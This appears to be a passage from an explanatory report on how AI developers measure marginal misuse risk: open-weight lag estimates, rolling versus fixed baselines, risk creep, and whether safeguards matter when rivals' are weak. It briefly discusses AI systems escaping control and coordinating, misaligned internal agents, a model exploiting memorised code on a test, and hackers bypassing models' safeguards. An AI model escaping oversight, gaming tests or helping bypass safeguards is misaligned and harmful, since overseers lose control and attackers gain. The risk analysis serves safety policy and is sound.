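| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Lee and Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Open models in general | About 7 | Epoch AI |

These figures are less precise than they look. In the data behind the four-month estimate, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval extends from below the score of GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, to above the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after it. Errors that affect all the models alike would partly cancel, so the lag is probably less uncertain than this interval suggests.

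AISI based its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. On the simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag behind the best closed models on that test was longer than AISI's range. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

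In AISI's internal tests, the cyber lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it appeared to be shrinking. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown again, because Epoch AI used different tests. But closed models had improved unusually fast in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

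All these estimates measure past lags, but a laboratory about to release a model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it. That is harder to estimate because the longest lags may not have ended yet. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's Astra models took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No one yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to do the same.

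The capability gap that open-weight models still have to close can suggest a longer lag than the historical average does. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap since January 2026 at eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If open-weight developers needed eight months to gain eight points, the invented model would add 0.08 successes, twice what a four-month lag implies. Those developers may be faster, since they can learn from what others have already built.

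### Why the lag differs by capability

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the top US models in maths, but was closer to GPT-5, from eight months earlier, in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. One likely reason is that developers can check maths answers automatically, which makes it easier to train a model on many problems. A long network attack also requires a model to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. When a model stalls halfway, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry on with a long task.

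The lag also depends on what kind of advance the closed model made. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. But DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open model trained to reason at length, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

AISI therefore warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. In biology, a lag in months is hard to estimate. On some of the biology tests described earlier, gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3, and Zhang notes that on one of them the best models were within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. When all the leading models score about the same on a test, it can't show how many months separate them. These tests also don't measure laboratory skill.

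The lag also depends on an attacker's resources. Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier. The wait is shorter for someone who can rent a server to run the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware.

### Why equal scores may overstate the match

Open-weight models look about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that their developers let some public test questions into the training data, or tune their models to do well on the tests. It speculates that the gap is even larger on real work, because the big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from customers.

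Memorised answers can also make the lag between closed and open-weight models look too short. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for flaws that the security company Irregular had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of these it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation makes the lag look too short only if open-weight models rely on it more.

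A match on one benchmark is weak evidence of a match overall. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its lag on the broader cyber index is six to seven months.

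Some errors make the lag look too long. Researchers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose servers sometimes slightly degrade the models' performance. Benchmark organisers also tend to test more closed models, which gives those models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. The private figure of eight to ten months could therefore be too high. If the true lag in the invented case is nine months rather than five, the added risk is 0.09 rather than 0.05.

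A rival can also match a model's risk before matching its benchmark scores. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose a closed model could give attackers a 1.00% chance of success, but its safeguards reduce that to 0.60%. An open-weight rival that gives them a 0.60% chance already matches the closed model's risk, however far behind it is on benchmarks.

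### When a release speeds up its rivals

The calculation so far assumes that the rival would arrive on the same date whether or not the laboratory released its model, but a release may bring that date forward. Published details can show competitors which methods work, and even without details, competitors learn that the capability is possible. They can also train their own models on the released model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. A competitor that fears losing customers may also hurry its own release.

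Suppose the rival arrives five months after the release but would have taken nine months without it. In the world with the release, attackers have a 1.00% chance of success from the first day. In the world without it, they have 0.40% for nine months. The added risk is

$$0.12 \times \frac{9}{12} = 0.09$$

successes, compared with 0.05 for a calculation based on the observed lag. The other 0.04 comes from the last four months, when attackers would have had neither model if the laboratory had held back. Published lags can't reveal this, because they all come from a history in which the closed models did come out. If releases speed up rivals, those lags are too short for estimating what a release adds.

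Bringing rival models forward can matter most when a closed model is well protected. If its safeguards stopped every attacker, the model would add no successes directly. But if it brought an open-weight rival forward by four months, it would still add 0.04 successes through that rival.

A single release may speed up rivals only slightly when several companies offer similar models, but the size of the effect is unknown. A competitor that can distil from any of five closed models loses little if one of them is missing. Theft could also speed up a rival without any release. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) includes theft, distillation and rival releases among the ways to get a substitute, but leaves for future work a version in which the release policy changes how hard people try to get one.

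### What defenders can do in the meantime

The lag gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, when they can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses a broader term, *adaptation buffer*, for the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it.

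Toner, who works on AI policy, argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever is a mistake. The first model to reach a given level may need a huge computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so restrictions would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. Her examples of how to use the time before the capability spreads are helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already defended this kind of *societal adaptation* as a complement to limits on what models can do.

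The buffer can be longer than the lag because it starts when people can foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays in open release.

If a laboratory keeps its model from everyone, defenders also lose time to prepare. Suppose access to the new model would let them halve attackers' chance of success after five months of work. If they start when the closed model appears, they finish just as the open-weight rival arrives, and attackers then succeed 0.10 times a year instead of 0.20. If they can start only when the rival arrives, the higher rate lasts another five months, which adds about 0.04 successful attacks.

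Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders finish in time. They have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public after *τ* years. If defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* per year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, then

$$P(\text{defenders finish first}) = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

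In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average to complete deployment (*μ* = 2.5), and attackers take just over a year to find a substitute (*λ* = 0.95). A five-month head start would be enough about 55% of the time. In another example, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year head start would be enough only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely improve those odds because attackers usually find a substitute first.

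Many organisations are slow to adapt. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risks, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Even a completed fix may not protect anyone immediately. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update.

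GLM-5.3's release was an early test of what happens when the lag ends. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers it the first open-weight model with hacking ability comparable to Mythos Preview's, although the broader cyber index suggests it was still behind. More than a month after its weights became public, he saw little evidence of new harm and wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious security flaws then became public in October. Lambert largely kept to his view that an open-weight Mythos would have caused an acceleration, not a step change, but said he was nervous about it.

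The calm and the October wave are both inconclusive. Disclosures count flaws that people found, often in order to fix them, so they don't measure successful attacks. And by the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected organisations had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair their software, which may partly explain the quiet weeks that followed. An open-weight Mythos in April would have given attackers the same tool before any of that work.

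Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always succeed. It could fail if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape control.

### When harm outlasts the lag

The lag limits how many extra attacks succeed, but not how long the damage from each one lasts. A virus released in the third month can keep spreading for years, and stolen medical records can't be made private again. The harm per success therefore has to include all the damage an attack causes, even damage that occurs long after a rival has caught up.

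Some attackers may also never switch to the rival. If two of the 20 attempts a year come from people who would otherwise stay with the older tool, which has a 0.40% success rate, the new model keeps adding 2 × 0.60% = 0.012 successes a year after the lag ends. After just over four years, these add up to 0.05, as much as the model added in its first five months. Commey similarly expects opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to find substitutes, to gain far more from an open release than well-resourced attackers do.

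Open weights can make added risk return after it has disappeared. Suppose a closed rival with weak safeguards matches an open-weight model after five months, and its developer tightens those safeguards a year later. The open-weight model would again be the best tool available to attackers. Its developer couldn't do the same, because nobody can ensure that people who have downloaded a model adopt a later fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but that mainly hinders casual users.

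## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with each release?

Developers need both kinds of baseline. A *rolling baseline* changes with each release to include the models then available, so it shows how much one more release would change the risk. To see how much risk has built up over time, developers need a *fixed baseline*, which stays at a named past date. A developer that uses only a rolling baseline can find every release acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

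Alaga and Chen describe this danger in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They call a fixed baseline, such as 2023-level technology, "pre-AI" and one that is updated to include new models "post-AI".

Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies differ in the baselines they use, so two companies could report very different added risks for equally dangerous models. In mid-2025, for example, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft counted the open-weight models then available, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Alaga and Chen are more concerned that developers in general will shift towards post-AI baselines.

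### How small additions add up

Suppose the invented attackers, who make 20 attempts a year, all switch to each new model as it appears. Each release raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, so after ten releases the chance has risen from 0.10% without AI to 1.00%. Every laboratory follows a rule against releasing a model that adds more than 0.02 expected successes a year.

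| Release | Chance per attempt | Successes a year added to the previous model | Successes a year added to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.19% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2nd | 0.28% | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 5th | 0.55% | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| 10th | 1.00% | 0.018 | 0.180 |

With a rolling baseline, every release adds 0.018 successes and stays under the limit. Together the ten releases add 0.18, nine times the limit. If the baseline were fixed at having no AI, only the first release would pass.

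Let *R₀* be the expected successes a year without AI, and *Rₖ* the number after release *k*. The additions sum to

$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_{10} - R_9) = R_{10} - R_0$$

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, so the total doesn't depend on the number of steps. A single model that took attackers from 0.10% to 1.00% would add 0.18 successes and fail the test. If the same improvement were split evenly across 100 releases, each release would add only 0.0018, less than a tenth of the limit, but the total would still be 0.18. A developer that releases often can therefore meet a per-release limit more easily, even without intending to evade it.

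The total can grow even faster if the limit is a percentage. If each release may raise the existing risk by up to 10%, the risk after 25 releases could be almost 11 times as high as at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth of this kind if developers use existing models as the baseline. It especially objects to developers comparing each open-weight release with their own previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope".

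### The case for moving the baseline

A rolling baseline describes what a single decision can change. Cancelling the tenth release would prevent 0.018 successes a year, not 0.18, because the other nine models would still be available.

Williams and colleagues mention that people occasionally reason this way about biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen would add a risk that didn't exist before. They point out that biological research has much stricter regulatory oversight than AI.

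A fixed baseline also eventually flags every new model. Suppose that after the tenth release, another laboratory wants to release a modest model that gives attackers a 0.50% chance of success. It adds 0.08 successes compared with no AI, which is four times the limit. But the attackers already use a model that gives them a 1.00% chance, so they have no reason to switch to a worse one. A test that flags this harmless release along with far more dangerous ones can't help a laboratory decide which models to release. It could still help a government, because the repeated failures show that the total added risk passed the limit long ago.

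The Frontier Model Forum also objects that a developer that keeps to a fixed standard could fall behind rivals with less stringent safeguards, and may be unable to maintain that standard without industry-wide or international rules. This is plausible, though the Forum's members are AI developers who would have to meet the stricter standard.

The Forum also observes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose better laboratory kits have raised the chance of success without AI from 0.10% to 0.30% since 2023. Researchers who used the world of 2023 as the baseline would wrongly attribute those 0.20 percentage points to AI. They could avoid this error with a baseline that permanently excludes AI but is updated to include other technology, such as today's kits. However, nobody can observe a present-day world without AI, so researchers would have to estimate how attackers would do in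 it.

### The case against moving it

The Forum calls the gradual growth in the table "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a limit but together add a lot. Williams and colleagues compare it to slowly heating water that a frog fails to notice. Ziosi and colleagues worry that comparisons with competitors' models also encourage a false sense of safety, because the added risk in each new assessment is small whatever the total has reached.

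One reckless release can also raise the baseline for everyone. Suppose a developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that raises attackers' chance of success from 0.10% to 0.91% in one step. The next laboratory can then release a model that raises it to 1.00% and truthfully report adding only 0.018 successes a year, the same as a laboratory in the gradual example.

A rolling baseline also makes the differences harder to measure. By the formula given earlier for comparing test scores, researchers would need about 1,050 attempts with each tool to distinguish a 1.00% chance of success from 0.10%. They would need about 183,000 to distinguish it from 0.91%, the rate with the previous model. Ten laboratories in a row could each run a reasonable test, find no significant difference from the previous model, and conclude that their own model added no risk. A comparison of the tenth model with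 no AI would be much more likely to reveal the increase.

The rolling figure also leaves out any risk that the tenth release adds by speeding up later models, as in the earlier example of a rival that arrives sooner.

### Why a similar rule works for trains

The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation also uses a baseline that can move, but it avoids most of these problems. In symbols, its requirement that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art is

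$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{existing}}$$

The laboratories' rule in the example instead allows

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{existing}} + 0.02$$

If every new rail system meets the GAMAB condition, the tenth can't be riskier than the first. The laboratories' condition gives developers a new allowance of 0.02 successes a year with each AI model they release, so ten releases that all meet it can together add up to 0.2 successes a year.

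Applied strictly to AI, GAMAB would have stopped the first of the ten releases, because that model raised the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.19%. Developers could release more capable models only if safeguards or other precautions kept those models from being more useful to attackers. Many developers would consider this far too strict, and someone would have to stop those who refused to comply.

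Without such enforcement, even a strict version of GAMAB could fail. If one developer publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers a 0.55% chance of success, that model becomes part of the existing state of the art. Other developers can then release models that give attackers up to the same chance and still satisfy the rule. GAMAB limits risk to the existing level, so it can't keep total risk low if that level is rising. Ziosi and colleagues note that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against acceptability criteria set in advance, within a stable baseline. AI developers have no shared or stable baseline.

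Even when each new system replaces the old one, risk can rise gradually without being noticed. Suppose an organisation makes 20 successive replacements and checks each against its predecessor with MARIA, the comparison method by Chen and colleagues. If each system is 2% riskier than the one before, and the method can't detect a difference that small, the final system will be 49% riskier than the original process. The organisation could discover this by comparing the final system with the original process, provided it had kept enough records to do so.

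### Reporting both baselines, with a date

Alaga and Chen's first recommendation is that developers clarify whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. This would take almost no effort and would let readers understand why one company reports 0.018 and another 0.18 for the same kind of release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that comparing a model with other available models could be valuable but should not be the only comparison, so a developer that followed this advice would report at least two figures.

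Estimating the extra figure can take a lot of work. For the no-AI estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, at least one specialist reviewed each scenario in full, on top of the parameter-by-parameter modelling described earlier. But the no-AI world is the same for every developer, so one organisation could estimate it and share the result. Agreeing on which figure should decide a release may be harder. The tenth laboratory could publish both 0.018 and 0.18, then go ahead because of the smaller one.

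A fixed baseline also needs a date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. If the rule doesn't specify a starting point, developers can measure the rise from the latest model each time, and the limit resets with every release.

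A year alone may be too vague to define a baseline. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a "2023" baseline could include it or leave it out. Researchers can still download open-weight models from that year, but they can't give volunteers the internet of 2023 or make them forget what they have since learned about using AI. Recording results on a fixed set of tasks at the baseline date would be better, although researchers might later find they chose the wrong tasks.

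### A limit on the total

Alaga and Chen also recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which requires someone to decide what level is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capabilities, but a limit on the combined risk from all models is difficult to check because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack.

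Expressing the limit as a ratio avoids part of this difficulty. For instance, a government could decide that AI must not make attempts more than five times as likely to succeed as they would be without it. In the example, the fourth release takes the ratio to 4.6 and the fifth to 5.5, so the fifth would break the limit. The number of attempts cancels out, as in the earlier algebra, as long as AI doesn't encourage more people to try.

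A limit on the total also has to cover many developers. Suppose the ten releases together may add no more than 0.10 successes a year. The first five add a total of 0.09, so the sixth would break the limit even though it adds the same amount as each of the others. If the allowance goes to whoever releases first, developers have a reason to rush. If a regulator divides it up instead, the regulator has to decide how much risk each developer may add, and needs the legal power to enforce that decision.

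Bringing the total back down is harder still. After all ten releases, getting below 0.10 would mean withdrawing the last five models or protecting them much better. If the owner of the tenth refused, attackers would keep using it and the total would stay at 0.18. If its weights were public, the owner couldn't withdraw it. The remaining option is to make attacks harder by other means, such as better screening of DNA orders. If screening halved every attacker's chance of success, successes would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, 0.08 above the original level. Measures like this take time to put in place, which is a good reason to prepare them before the total reaches the limit.

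### Who would keep count?

Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise is especially likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total. Alaga and Chen also recommend more transparency about risk factors, which would help whoever did the monitoring. In the example with 20 attackers, useful information would include how well the models perform for attackers, how effective their safeguards are, and how many people would switch from one model to another.

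The monitoring body couldn't always get the total by adding up what developers report. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes using marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks. One argument in the discussion is that, with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter replies with a hypothetical case in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough by then, and the outcome depends on the first developer to build one.

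On those numbers, the chance of disaster is about 89%. If one developer gave up, it would fall only to about 86%, because the other two would probably still build such a system. Each developer could therefore report a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points. The three reports would add up to about 9 points, a tenth of the real total, because each developer counts both of the others as part of the baseline. The additions in the table, by contrast, sum correctly because each laboratory compares its model only with those released earlier.

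Someone therefore has to assess the industry as a whole. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to do this regularly for the near-term risk that people lose control of the most advanced AI systems. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered risks from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally, so it couldn't show how much all available models together help people carry out attacks.

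The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current standard, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That information would help anyone tracking the total risk. But the commitment uses a rolling baseline, so it would allow weak safeguards if the industry's standard were weak.

Ziosi and colleagues list the measurement of accumulated risk as an open problem, and suggest that developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies should work on it. They classify it as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus. That classification seems optimistic for misuse, because an assessor would need to know how attackers choose among models from many companies. Even the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people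 use it on their own computers.

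## Do strong safeguards still matter when a rival's are weak?

Strong safeguards usually still matter, because some people will keep using a protected model even when an unprotected one is available. How much they matter depends on the kind of harm. Safeguards may do little against a skilled attacker who can easily switch models, but safeguards against bad medical advice protect a company's own users whatever its rivals do.

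### The case for lowering them

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. Without safeguards, either model gives an attacker a 1.00% chance of success. The first company's safeguards cut that to 0.30%, and the second company has none. If all 20 of the invented attackers use the second company's model, they succeed an average of 0.2 times a year. The first company could remove its safeguards without changing that number, because none of the attackers use its model.

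Safeguards also cost money and get in the way of honest users. Security professionals look for software flaws for a living, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. If only one company has strong safeguards, it may lose customers without preventing any attacks, although Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on improving cybersecurity. One of his examples is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model.

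The safeguards barely slowed this hacker, so removing them would have changed little even if no rival model existed. The case is weaker evidence that attackers will switch to a rival model, because he used models with stronger safeguards than their open-weight competitors.

### What a company would have to establish

According to Williams and colleagues, a company can justify lowering its safeguards only if it knows that the rival's model is dangerously capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

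Companies find it hard to judge even their own models' capabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or overstate what the model can do.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outside testing reveals only part of the rest. For example, a tester can see a refusal but not the monitoring that would get an account banned a week later. Two companies can also protect their models equally well by different methods. Since companies appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, they are unlikely to measure a rival's reliably.

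Both of these judgements are much easier if the rival's model has open weights, because the company can test it directly. The case for lowering safeguards then rests on firmer evidence than it would if the rival's model were closed.

To estimate the effect on total risk, a company has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much. Williams and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks didn't explain how they would do any of this. Commercial pressure could also bias the estimate. If a company is 80% sure of each of the three claims, and its errors are independent, it should be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

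### Would attackers really switch?

For misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, and may simply pick a famous one. Suppose 5 of the 20 attackers know only about the first company's protected model. While its safeguards are in place, the expected number of successes a year is

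$$15 \times 1.00\% + 5 \times 0.30\% = 0.165$$

Without them, the number rises to 0.2. The company expected to add no risk, but it has raised the total by 21%.

Switching can also be hard for people who know about the alternative. Besides paying for hardware, an attacker may have to rebuild tools designed around a particular product. Uren describes a similar problem with ordinary malware. In November 2025, police disrupted Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information such as passwords. Criminals could find newer alternatives but had to spend time and effort adapting their attacks. Criminals had earlier moved to Rhadamanthys itself when police shut down other malware, so having to switch slows people down but often doesn't stop them.

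Two models can also be more useful together than separately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combining models produced several kinds of harmful output at much higher rates than either model alone. If access to both unprotected models raised the invented attackers' chance of success from 1.00% to 1.20%, removing the first company's safeguards would add 0.04 successes a year, even if all 20 attackers already used the rival's model.

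### Which models do offenders use?

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows offenders using mainstream products that have safeguards. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums up to December 2025, then added data up to July 2026. ChatGPT came up most often among the products they searched for. Models sold specifically for crime attracted much curiosity, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners used them successfully.

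Safeguards seem to have made a difference on these forums. From late 2024, users complained that workarounds were increasingly hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where workarounds keep working, but these models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale. Their data cover low-level forums, not governments or organised gangs, and people who succeed may not post about it.

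Researchers at Cisco studied AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers mostly used closed models and easily got round the models' safeguards. Hackers who expose their logs may be unusually careless, and more careful ones may use other tools. Some offenders may use a mainstream model without realising it. Google found that underground services such as Xanthorox claimed to be independent models but actually relied on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed.

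In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that a protected model still attracts attackers, but Anthropic can't tell how many other attackers use something else. Monitoring can be useful even when it fails to stop an attack, because Anthropic used the findings to improve its detection systems and shares technical signs of attacks with governments and other companies.

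Attackers also seem to be starting to switch models. ReliaQuest, a security company, sees criminals' preferences shifting towards open-weight models that don't refuse requests, although closed models still appeal to those who want better results. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that attackers have more options outside monitored services as open-weight models improve.

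Offenders' current choices don't show what they would do if the model they use refused more requests. Some may use a closed model because its safeguards are easy to get round, and might switch to another model if the company tightened them. This uncertainty matters less to a company considering lowering its safeguards, because offenders who already use its model would benefit without switching.

Fake sexual images of real people show how a mainstream product can add harm even when alternatives exist. Hughes and colleagues found a forum user selling such images for a dollar each in 2023. In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, to make them with very little effort, which led to calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model any untrained user can misuse has a clearly different effect from one whose safeguards take significant effort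 to bypass.

### Accidents and loss of control

People who get dangerous health advice from a chatbot are harmed by whichever model they happen to use, since they weren't looking for the one with the weakest safeguards. Total harm therefore grows with the number of people who use unsafe models. Williams and colleagues also give the examples of chatbots that assist suicide attempts or contribute to "AI psychosis", a name for severe mental health effects linked to chatbot use. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

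Suppose each of the two companies has 10 million users, and the second company still has no safeguards. Each year, a model without safeguards gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000, and a model with safeguards gives it to one in a million. The yearly chance that people lose control of a model is 1% without safeguards and 0.1% with them.

| Harm in a year | First company keeps its safeguards | First company removes them |
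|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, if all attackers use the second company's model | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Users who get seriously harmful advice | 110 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one loss of control | 1.1% | 2.0% |

For loss of control, each system is a further chance of failure. If *n* systems each have an independent chance *p* of escaping control, then

$$P(\text{at least one escapes}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

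If each system has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% for two systems and 4.9% for five. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems could make matters worse by exchanging code and strategies or amplifying each other's harmful behaviour.

The chance would rise less if the systems tended to fail together, for example because both companies used the same flawed training method. It would also rise less if the other systems were already very likely to fail, as in the earlier forum example with three reckless developers.

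### How standards could fall

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these comparisons could weaken safeguards across the industry. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. Standards can also slip gradually, through small reductions that add up like the releases in the previous section.

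A sudden fall is easier to notice and more likely to provoke a public backlash, but it may happen before a regulator can respond. A gradual fall leaves more time to respond but provides no obvious moment to object.

A mistaken belief about a rival could lead both companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose one company wrongly concludes that its rival has weak safeguards, and lowers its own. The rival can then correctly point to the first company's weak safeguards and lower its own too. If it does, the first company's belief becomes true, and each company can cite the other as its reason for not restoring its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow companies to weaken their standards collectively.

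To guard against a race to the bottom, OpenAI promised in its April 2025 framework that if it lowered its safeguards because of another developer, it would say so publicly and keep them "more protective" than that developer's. If every company kept such a promise, they couldn't repeatedly lower their safeguards below one another's.

But one large drop would still be possible. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 90% of harmful requests and a rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI also promised to make a change only if the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't meaningfully increase, which might rule out a drop that large. That condition is the main limit on such a drop, and it depends on the same difficult judgement about total risk.

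### Does holding back help the least careful?

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company that paused to build better safeguards while others carried on could make the world less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In February 2026, Anthropic therefore dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and it now presents some of the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

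This is a better argument against pausing than against protecting a model already on sale. A company can refuse dangerous requests without giving up its lead, unless the safeguards are so expensive or annoying that many customers leave. Anthropic itself promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The argument against expensive protection from theft is stronger when an equally capable open-weight model is available, because attackers have little reason to steal what they can download.

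In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund think being honest about these constraints is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals' were weak. Using that exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the more detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

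Restraint can also spread from one company to others. Anthropic says that its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have since added similar safeguards against biological weapons. Those companies might have done so anyway, and Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to put in place, but it doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up. Williams and Freund hope other companies will make similar promises and start a "race to the top".

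## Who is responsible when several models could have enabled the same harm?

The developer of the model the attacker used is the clearest candidate for responsibility, even if another company's model would have worked just as well. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far responsibility extends to the other developers, and under the simplest legal test, none of them is responsible.

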